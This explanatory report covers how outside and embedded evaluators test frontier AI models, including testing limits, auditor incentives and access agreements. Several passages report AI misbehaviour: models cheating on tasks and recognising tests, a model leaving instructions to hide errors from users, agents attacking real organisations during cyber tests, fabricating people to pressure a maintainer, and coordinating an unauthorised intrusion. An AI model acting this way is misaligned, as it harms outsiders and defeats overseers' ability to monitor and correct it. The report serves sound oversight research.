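Many outside testers get much less time than the red-teamers of GPT-5.6 Sol. For OpenAI's later Astra model, SecureBio agreed to five business days, received four, and narrowed its assessment to fit. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* contrasts this with AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, under which an independent assessment often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI abilities, told NPR that testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. More computers can speed up the tests, but somebody still has to read the results. METR's reviewers discovered by reading results that half of GPT-5.4's apparent time horizon came from cheating.

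Models also increasingly recognise tests. Apollo Research found that in 16% of samples, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its behaviour, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may suspect tests less often, or it may write its suspicions down less often. When Apollo gave the model a reason to answer badly on purpose (*sandbagging*), its accuracy did not fall, which is some evidence that its scores on ability tests reflect what it can do. Test recognition is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested would pass them. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned publicly that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching.

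Even an honest result may not carry over to ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to show that results mean much outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, thinks the problem worsens as testers move from single models to agents with tools and then to groups of agents, because each step adds new sources of variation. But Mallen also believes that evaluations have produced strong evidence that current models do not cheat in pursuit of some long-term goal, which is one of the more important things to know about them.

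Results from different groups are hard to combine. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model it had tested on the same software, while UK AISI found attempted cheating in 12% of its cybersecurity samples, slightly less than the 15% for GPT-5.5. Both findings can be right, because the tasks differed and METR suspects that the wording of instructions affects how often a model cheats. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, is running a project on this problem for biology tests. It treats a result as describing the model together with its settings, tools, safeguards and available resources, not the model alone. The number of tokens allowed can matter a great deal. When UK AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens in a simulated attack, performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit.

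Common rules for outside testing are incomplete. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for how developers report chemical and biological tests, and SecureBio applies its own extended version of AEF-1 to every assessment. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union, has issued guidance for third-party evaluators. The guidance does not cover red-teaming or tests of agents, the areas where METR and UK AISI had the most trouble.

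### OpenAI's proposals for better evaluations

OpenAI has published two sets of proposals. The November 2025 set focused on its working relationship with testers. OpenAI promised them secure access to early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and the chain of thought when a safety question required it, and offered payment that does not depend on the result.

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI says each report should name the claim being tested, which may be that a model has some ability, that a safeguard withstands some attack, or that one model outperforms another. The tester should describe the budget and the *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools and memory and lets it retry. The report should also explain how the tester checked for known sources of error, including cheating, refusals, sandbagging, faulty tasks, and answers the model had already seen in training.

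METR's report, published four weeks later, shows why this disclosure is useful. METR explained how it defined cheating and gave all three estimates, so readers can see how little the headline number means. The playbook also makes results from different groups easier to compare, since testers who state their budgets and harnesses can at least see why they disagree. But testers still have to choose, as OpenAI acknowledges, between using the same harness for every model, which a fair comparison requires, and using the best harness for each model to find its highest ability.

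The proposals do less about the other limits. Neither document sets a minimum testing period, so SecureBio's four days would not violate either one. Testers should look for signs that a model recognised the test, but reporting the problem does not solve it. The playbook explicitly leaves open how outsiders should evaluate a model's tendency to misbehave, which is the area where prediction is weakest. It also allows testers to omit details for security or confidentiality. OpenAI does not always follow its own advice in its publications. The playbook calls for reports to explain how confirmed cheating affected the score, but the system card's summary of METR's work, published six weeks later, does not explain this.

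### When tests reached real systems

Testing a model's hacking ability can itself do damage, particularly when the tester has switched off the safeguards. In late July and August 2026, it emerged that two outside testers, the private security company Irregular and UK AISI, had run cybersecurity evaluations in which models acted against real people and organisations. These cases are separate from OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had broken out of one of the company's own test environments.

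Irregular had meant to seal its tests off from the internet, but a configuration error left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In one case, a fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of that company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had attacked a real website in Irregular's tests, also because of a shared name.

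UK AISI deliberately connected its tests to the internet so that models could download tools as a human attacker would. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to place malicious code in a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

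Anthropic at first described the Irregular incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model fault, because its instructions had told Claude it had no internet access. After a longer investigation, Anthropic (2026) now thinks the models also discounted strong evidence that their targets were real, and it is most worried about Mythos 5. Anthropic had seen no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its checks before release, which had never included an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. When Anthropic later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

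Responsibility for this kind of damage is unsettled. Irregular built the faulty environment. Anthropic supplied models without their usual safeguards, gave them false information about the internet and set no limits on where they could search. Neither company watched the runs closely enough to stop them. Anthropic is planning its repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is useful for engineers but does not determine who would compensate a victim. OpenAI attributes its incident with Irregular to the test environment and has promised to review how it approves risky tests. The contract terms it published in 2025 cover confidentiality and publication but not damage to outsiders.

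There is a good case for holding both the tester and the developer responsible. The tester controls the network, while the developer decides to release a model without safeguards and usually knows more about what it can do. If only the tester were liable, victims might not be compensated, since a small company or non-profit may be unable to pay for the damage a powerful model can do. The victims never agreed to take part and may not know that anything has happened. The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach, three days after identifying the incidents, had not noticed the intrusions. UK AISI detected its problem on 28 July and informed OpenAI on 3 August.

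UK AISI stopped its tests within about an hour of discovery. Later that day, it cut off all users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Out-Law. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for "several weeks", according to Reuters. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it now asks testers to keep tests off the internet by default, have the model try to escape under supervision before the real test begins, confirm that the task has a solution, state what is off limits, and monitor every run live. METR has agreed to investigate the Irregular incidents independently, for an initial eight weeks.

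These precautions are sensible but take time. A tester with four days can hardly spend two of them checking the environment, so developers that demand safer tests will also have to allow longer ones.

### Testing without an invitation

Researchers can also test a model after release without asking the developer. They do not get a version without guardrails, usually cannot see the chain of thought, and start when the public is already exposed to the model. But the developer does not choose them, set their questions or limit their time. Independent researchers have found, for example, that safeguards can fail when a user writes in a less common language.

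A *bug bounty* is a company's standing offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw under its rules. Software companies have used bounties for years, and AI developers adopted them mainly for conventional security problems such as unauthorised access to an account. A researcher who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon has found a different kind of flaw, and may have broken the terms of service by looking for it. In 2024 the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, published a proposal by researchers who had found such prohibitions at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and two other companies. A developer could close the researcher's account or even sue, which puts honest researchers at risk but does little to stop criminals, who largely ignore such terms.

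The proposal called for a *safe harbour*, a promise by companies not to punish research done in good faith. The legal part would stop them from suing researchers, in particular under American laws on computer intrusion and on bypassing copyright protection, and the technical part would stop them from suspending researchers' accounts. To qualify, researchers would have to follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws, respect users' privacy and avoid disrupting its service.

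One objection to the safe harbour is that an attacker can claim to be a researcher. Under the proposal, a researcher would have to justify the work afterwards, in court if necessary, and anything already illegal would stay illegal. That deals with lawsuits better than with account suspensions, because a company that sees somebody extracting dangerous information has to decide at once whether to cut them off. The proposal accepts that some cases would need advance approval or an independent review of suspensions. The incidents of 2026 add another difficulty, because an agent can harm outsiders even when the researcher means well. A safe harbour for that kind of work would need rules on containment as well as disclosure.

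Over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing protection to some research on model safety, but the wider response was limited. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) examined seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection, although many prominent companies had promised the White House in 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

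Some narrower channels exist. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 lists a bug bounty for biology alongside the evaluations by SecureBio and CAISI, which extends bounties beyond conventional security. Anthropic has a public disclosure policy with a form for reporting security vulnerabilities. Neither amounts to the safe harbour that the researchers proposed for work companies have not invited, because a bounty protects only invited work.

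## Evaluators who work inside the companies

The outside groups that tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release worked with a nearly finished model. An *embedded evaluator* works inside an AI company, with access to its staff, internal systems and models that are still in training. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators. In October, Anthropic gave a team from METR nearly the same access as an employee. OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations in November.

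### Why a test before release can come too late

A developer can use a model on the company's own code and experiments before anyone outside the company has tested it. METR argued in January 2025 that models can therefore be dangerous before their public release, and that testing before release does not adequately manage the risk. Inside an AI company, an *agent* (a model that acts through software tools, with little supervision) may work close to the systems that train its successor. If it misbehaves there, a test in the week before launch will be too late to prevent it.

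Some misbehaviour also first appears during training. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A tester who sees only the final checkpoint might or might not notice that a model hides errors. An evaluator with access to the training records can look for when the behaviour began and which rewards encouraged it.

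The danger from internal use depends on the model and on the company, including what it permits its agents to access, whether software monitors them, and whether a person reads the alarms. Evaluators cannot measure these safeguards by sending questions to the model. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and in October METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with a colleague from Redwood Research. These exercises are probably the best evidence for embedding evaluators, because both exposed weaknesses that the companies' own staff had missed while building and running the systems.

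The third reason is that models can recognise tests, which already weakens the results of testing before release. Apollo Research (2026) concluded in May that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien also recommends standard access for third parties, but adds two measures that do not depend on them: keeping the model's written reasoning readable and strengthening safeguards after release.

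Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) had made the general argument two years earlier in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With *black-box* access, a tester can only give the model inputs and read its outputs. *White-box* access lets the tester examine the calculations inside the model or train it further. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have information such as the model's training data and the developer's own test results. Apollo contributed to the paper, and Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) explains that the main benefit is being able to see why a model acted as it did, which gives a tester better grounds for calling it safe than knowing only what it did.

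*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, also published in 2024, is more cautious. It treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and argues that it avoids some of the risks of deeper access. It also claims that black-box results will match how the system behaves in practice. That was a reasonable assumption about a model that cannot tell a test from ordinary work, but it no longer holds for the newest models. The paper's concern about risk is still valid, because an outsider who can read a company's training code can also leak it.

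In September 2026 Apollo Research extended the case for deeper access to training itself, arguing that outsiders should review the training run because tests of the final checkpoint are not enough. Under its proposal, the reviewer examines the company's secrets but publishes only a conclusion, so the developer gains credibility without making those secrets public. Apollo admits that developers know their own training runs better than an outsider ever could. But it argues that recognising a scheming model takes skills that developers don't need for building products, and that a specialist organisation can develop these skills and use them at several companies. This works only if reviews become normal across the industry, because a specialist with only one willing client has no other companies to compare it with.

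### METR's pilot at four companies

METR had tried a version of this in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a *rogue deployment*, meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without any human's knowledge or permission.

According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also shared a wide range of unpublished information on what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its models were improving. METR also used its own tests of public models, the developers' system cards and the results of the March exercise at Anthropic.

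METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its confidential information could be made public, and METR combined the four reports into one public report. The companies could withdraw during the process and have details removed, but they had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR assessed each company rather than a particular model, so it can repeat the assessment at regular intervals, regardless of launch plans.

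METR organised its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful things the agents are able to do, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt would get past the company's safeguards. METR concluded that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would survive a serious effort to shut it down. It expected this protection to weaken substantially within months as models improved.

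METR presented this as a judgement about what agents could have done, not as a count of what they had done. It is still a stronger finding than a test before release could have produced, because two of its three parts depend on how the companies use and monitor their models. The public version shows that the industry had a problem in March, but not whether one of the four companies had most of it. METR tried not to invite comparisons between them on ability or safety, partly to preserve its working relationships with them.

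Since autumn 2025, METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. In May, METR (2026) found that the part of Anthropic's February report on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. A reviewer can find faults like these from outside the company, but needs the company's own figures to find out how much AI is speeding up its research.

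### Two investigations after incidents

In July, agents at OpenAI worked together without permission to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The attack lasted several days, and the agents coordinated it on a shared message board that nobody had authorised.

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names them as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first invited them for two days and then asked them back twice.

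Their report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. It was 91 pages long to OpenAI's 37 but covered a shorter period. Fortune (2026) says OpenAI asked the outsiders to look only at 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Either way, the outsiders studied how the agents behaved before and during the attack, and only OpenAI's report also covers the days that followed. The public therefore has mainly OpenAI's word on how the company noticed the attack and responded, which is where it had the most reason to judge itself favorably.

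The investigators also had more material than three people could read. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More days on site would have helped, but evaluators will have the same problem under future agreements, because a company that runs thousands of agents produces records faster than any team can read them.

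METR had published its own idea of a proper investigation a month earlier. As The Decoder summarises it, investigators should be able to do four things:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read the complete transcripts, or rebuild the environment in which the incident happened
- interview staff
- search the training data automatically, for example to see how often similar incidents occurred in training

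For a still deeper investigation, METR suggests removing parts of the training data, training again, and checking whether the behaviour goes away. This comes closest to an experiment on the cause, but the extra training is expensive. METR accepts that a narrower first investigation can be worthwhile because it gets basic facts to the public quickly. The six days at OpenAI were closer to that kind of investigation than to the full list.

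METR is also investigating the Claude incidents in Irregular's tests. That work was under way in early October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR has an initial eight weeks, far longer than it had for the Hugging Face case. The task is also different, because METR needs to find out what in the models' training taught them to discount signs that their targets were real.

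### The September pledges and Anthropic's evaluators

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The first step of his plan was to place independent evaluators inside each company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would give outside evaluators similar access. Microsoft's Satya Nadella also welcomed the idea, but warned that a handful of organisations should not control the oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

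Six days later, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, with which it already had other business. Accenture will do the work through Faculty, its specialist AI firm, which is to red-team Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess their *alignment*, meaning whether a model pursues what its developers intend. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* quotes Anthropic's statement that embedded evaluators will have access "comparable to an employee's", observe models during training and verify that the company "is keeping its safety commitments". ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* adds that the exact details were still being worked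 out.

METR was the first evaluator to work inside one of the companies. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it has started to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

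The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it will generally try to share architectural details when a question requires them. The team also works apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who have other projects with Anthropic cannot see what the team sees. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it leaves the team's six members without most of METR's expertise.

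Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. It concedes that the comparison is imperfect. One large difference is that a bank cannot refuse its examiners, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

Other evaluators get less access than METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, describes three tiers. Evaluators in the first carry out a narrow investigation, those in the second receive more information, and those in the third have access like an employee's. Evaluators in the second and third tiers also have broader rights to publish than those in the first. METR is in the third tier. SecureBio is in the first, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk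 report, after a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. It describes all its partnerships except METR's as being at an early stage with more limited access. That would include Faculty, which Anthropic introduced in September with a promise of access like an employee's and which was still waiting for it a month later.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first long report from inside Anthropic, appeared on 5 November. It returns to the question of how much AI is speeding up AI research, which the February survey had answered badly. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October, starting a month before Amodei's essay. METR interviewed staff and saw figures on the main stages of training and the computing power that went into each, test results for internal models, and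 forecasts for future ones.

METR's assessment was inconclusive. Much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine them. Outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment still supports embedding evaluators in one respect, because an evaluator with the same data as Anthropic's researchers can report their uncertainty, which a company's published summary may leave out.

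### What OpenAI agreed with four evaluators

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November, the same week that California sued it over the Hugging Face attack and what the state says were dozens of similar incidents. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, quotes the terms at length. The four evaluators have separate jobs.

Apollo Research has the largest published commitment, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will ask whether models could covertly work against their developers, which Apollo calls subversion, by testing four claims:

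1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The order is sensible because a model might pass the second test by recognising that it is a test, while the first and third claims concern evidence that does not depend on fooling the model. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes it made during training, and behaviour that its monitoring flagged. Apollo can also see the results of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and is rewarded for good attempts. These records include the model's reasoning and rewards, so Apollo could in principle find a deceptive answer that earned a high score. Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims,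 models and periods, and it has not said when the work will start.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitoring may have missed. METR will use checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and the monitoring data, and will set its own priorities within the run. The two sides have only a preliminary agreement on a second, broader assessment of the monitoring itself, because they have not settled its scope.

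Transluce, another non-profit research group, will spend six weeks examining the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training, to judge how good they are and what they leave out. It will get selected models, the tests and their results, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Both sides plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how OpenAI uses the results in deciding whether to release a model.

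Goodfire works on *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will use the company's software to monitor training runs and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than evaluation, and that seems right. Helping a developer repair its model is valuable, but it gives the helper a stake in whether the repair worked.

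### How the access compares

METR's work inside Anthropic is the closest arrangement so far to what Amodei and Altman promised, so it is a useful standard for judging the agreements at OpenAI.

| Kind of access | METR at Anthropic | The evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models and checkpoints | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can use, without the model architecture | Selected models and checkpoints; for METR, those of one training run |
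| Training data and records | Training figures, computing power by stage and forecasts, in the assessment published in November | Relevant code, data and training results for Apollo; the model's attempts and monitoring records from one run for METR |
| Internal messages | Internal tools on about the same terms as the risk teams, except for legally privileged material | No access to Slack, the workplace messaging service |
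| Staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with a colleague | Apollo may suggest people to talk to, but OpenAI selects them; OpenAI also approves Transluce's contacts |
| Computing power | Company hardware | OpenAI supplies what Apollo and Transluce need for their tests |
| Checks on safety commitments | METR may publish findings on the company's practices | None in the first phase; Transluce may study release decisions in 2027 |

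OpenAI compares well on technical material. Apollo has far more access to training records and rewards than any outside tester received for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it may learn as much about its one question as it would at Anthropic. But it is less likely to come across other information by chance. An employee who reads internal messages may notice that a team has postponed a safety test or that engineers are worried about a model. An evaluator with an agreed list of documents and contacts learns of such things only if somebody on the list mentions them.

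This matters most for the last row. A company's safety framework is a set of promises about its own conduct, and the evidence of whether it keeps them is mostly in its messages, meetings and decisions. Mowshowitz regards checking these promises as the main function of an embedded evaluator and finds that none of OpenAI's four engagements does it. Anthropic has named it as part of the job, but no evaluator has yet published a full account of whether Anthropic keeps its commitments, so the two companies still differ on this point only in their intentions.

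### Whether OpenAI narrowed its promise

Critics immediately noticed the gap between the September pledge and the November terms. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators can investigate and gives each of them different terms. In October, METR had proposed that outsiders ideally have access to a company's code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR is "less expansive" than that proposal, which was for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents and gave the Hugging Face attack as its example.

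Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also called the agreements a retreat from what Altman had promised. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described watching outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access. Altman had already publicly committed to access like an employee's, so Balesni asked colleagues why the negotiations were necessary, and said nobody had a good answer. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, found METR's scope extremely narrow but considered the four projects reasonable as a first step.

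In its announcement, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also quotes, OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and says that longer-term embedded engagements will follow. It argues that the industry has no settled standards for this work, and that deep access has to be balanced against security, confidentiality and the integrity of the assessments. OpenAI ties the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord, which does not call for employee-like access. Apollo, which accepted the terms, calls its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader access and disclosure.

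Starting small has some merit. Others can check the answer to a fixed question more easily than the impressions an evaluator may form with unrestricted access to a company. Security is also a real concern, because an organisation that holds the secrets of several AI companies is an obvious target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its infrastructure, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

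Security concerns can justify keeping code on OpenAI's own machines or vetting the people who read it. They are a much weaker reason to let OpenAI choose which employees an evaluator meets, because an evaluator already bound to confidentiality is no more likely to leak what a critical employee says than what a loyal one says. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo must also send follow-up questions about confidential information through OpenAI, which gives the company advance notice of where the investigation is heading.

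The critics are right that OpenAI has delivered less than Altman promised, but after three weeks it is harder to say whether the company has abandoned the promise. The next stages will make that fairly clear, depending on whether OpenAI agrees with METR on the broader assessment and opens its release decisions to Transluce. METR was doing high-access work at Anthropic in August, before either chief executive had pledged anything, which weakens the argument that more access is impractical.

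### Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia

Two of the other four signatories of the White House accord, Google and Meta, had already given METR access for the spring pilot. METR also lists Amazon, which did not sign the accord, as having worked with it on pilot risk assessments. METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026, and a second round would show whether Google and Meta are willing to make such access routine.

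Musk backed Amodei's call for a slower pace, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang takes a different view of who should be responsible. He said at a conference in September that a company should not release a product if it lacks confidence in the product's safety. Many industries follow that rule, which gives responsibility to the people who know the product best. But a decision about release would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were running in a test inside OpenAI.

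## Who chooses the evaluators and who pays them

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose the evaluators who work inside their companies, and no outside body had to approve the choice. CNA reports that this worries experts, because an evaluator has a reason to please the company that chose it and pays it. The company can hire somebody else next time. An evaluator can give in to this pressure without lying, by agreeing to leave out an awkward topic, accepting the company's explanation of an odd result, or picking the milder of two defensible wordings. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that refusing payment does not solve the problem, because an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report still has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

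Even an evaluator that charges nothing needs things only the company can supply: access to unreleased models, computing power to run them and an invitation to the next round of tests. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it admits in a disclosure quoted by NPR that having access to non-public models and free use of the companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". This is partly why METR's report on its spring pilot did not compare the four companies for customers and legislators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators.

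Evaluators also rely on the company's staff to talk to them. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed this autumn, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI told CNBC that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak up. If he is right, outside evaluators will learn less from OpenAI's staff no matter who pays for the work.

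### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting factories must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there that randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

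Under the old rules, each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. The experiment instead assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers also repeated, or *back-checked*, a random fifth of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but 59% actually did. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limits. Plants under the new rules cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely emissions vary between plants), and the heaviest polluters cut theirs most. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants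 that had not chosen them, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from more honest auditors.

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Private AI evaluation today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | The plant | Random assignment | Usually the AI company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The company, donors or investors |
| Who repeats the measurements | Nobody whose results affect the auditor | Independent engineers, for a random fifth | Nobody routinely |
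| What the examiner measures against | Legal pollution limits | Legal pollution limits | Mostly the company's own safety framework |
| Who can act on a bad report | The regulator, which can close a plant | The regulator, which can close a plant | Mainly the company itself |

The result about auditors who worked under both systems applies most directly to AI. These auditors were qualified and had the regulator's approval, but they still distorted their reports when the plant was the customer. It would be surprising if AI evaluators were immune to this pressure, though they may face less of it. Gujarat's auditors did routine work that few people read, while METR's reports attract close scrutiny and its donors presumably value candour.

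The remedy is harder to apply to AI testing. A second engineer who measures the same chimney should get roughly the same number, but two honest teams testing the same model could disagree widely. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many interchangeable auditors, whereas the White House accord covers six companies, and a specialist in biology cannot stand in for one in deceptive behaviour. Pollution fell because plants feared a regulator that read the reports, and the accord gives no regulator that role. The experiment also changed at the same time who chose the auditors, who paid them and how their work was checked, so it is weak evidence for any proposal that copies only the central payment.

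### Who pays the evaluators now

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work of Accenture's AI firm, Faculty. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic justified this by the urgency of the work and said that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". The main conflict of interest is probably the companies' business partnership, since Accenture is large enough to lose the fee without much harm. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture to move large companies from trials of AI to full use, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude. A report that Claude was unsafe would therefore damage a product that Accenture's consultants help to sell.

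NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned this conflict. Clubic reports that the criteria for evaluators Anthropic published in October include holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. The joint business gives Accenture a reason to go easy on Claude, even if Accenture could argue that it doesn't depend on Anthropic. According to ITPro, Accenture will also evaluate other developers, which makes it less reliant on Anthropic. But a rival might reasonably ask whether a firm with a business built around Claude would judge a competing model fairly.

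METR relies on donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives public money from UK AISI and has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR refuses funding from AI companies and donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. Its earlier policy was less strict. Barnes, METR's founder, once wrote that it was open to gifts from employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding. METR still accepts free computing from the companies and calls the amount significant.

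METR can afford the stricter rule. In August it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC. It took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face attack.

Apollo Research takes the opposite view, that a developer should pay for an evaluation as it would for any other professional service. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo asks for fair market value until the field finds a better mechanism. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome and separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and it keeps staff off evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. This makes some sense, because outsiders can judge a published price more easily than free computing, and a field that depends on donors can shrink when they lose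 interest. But Apollo's rules cannot stop a client from going elsewhere after a bad result.

Other evaluators mix these sources of money. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, gets most of its funding from grants and donations but also takes money from large AI companies such as Google. OpenAI recruits and pays individual red-teamers, although Sherwood News notes that some decline the money.

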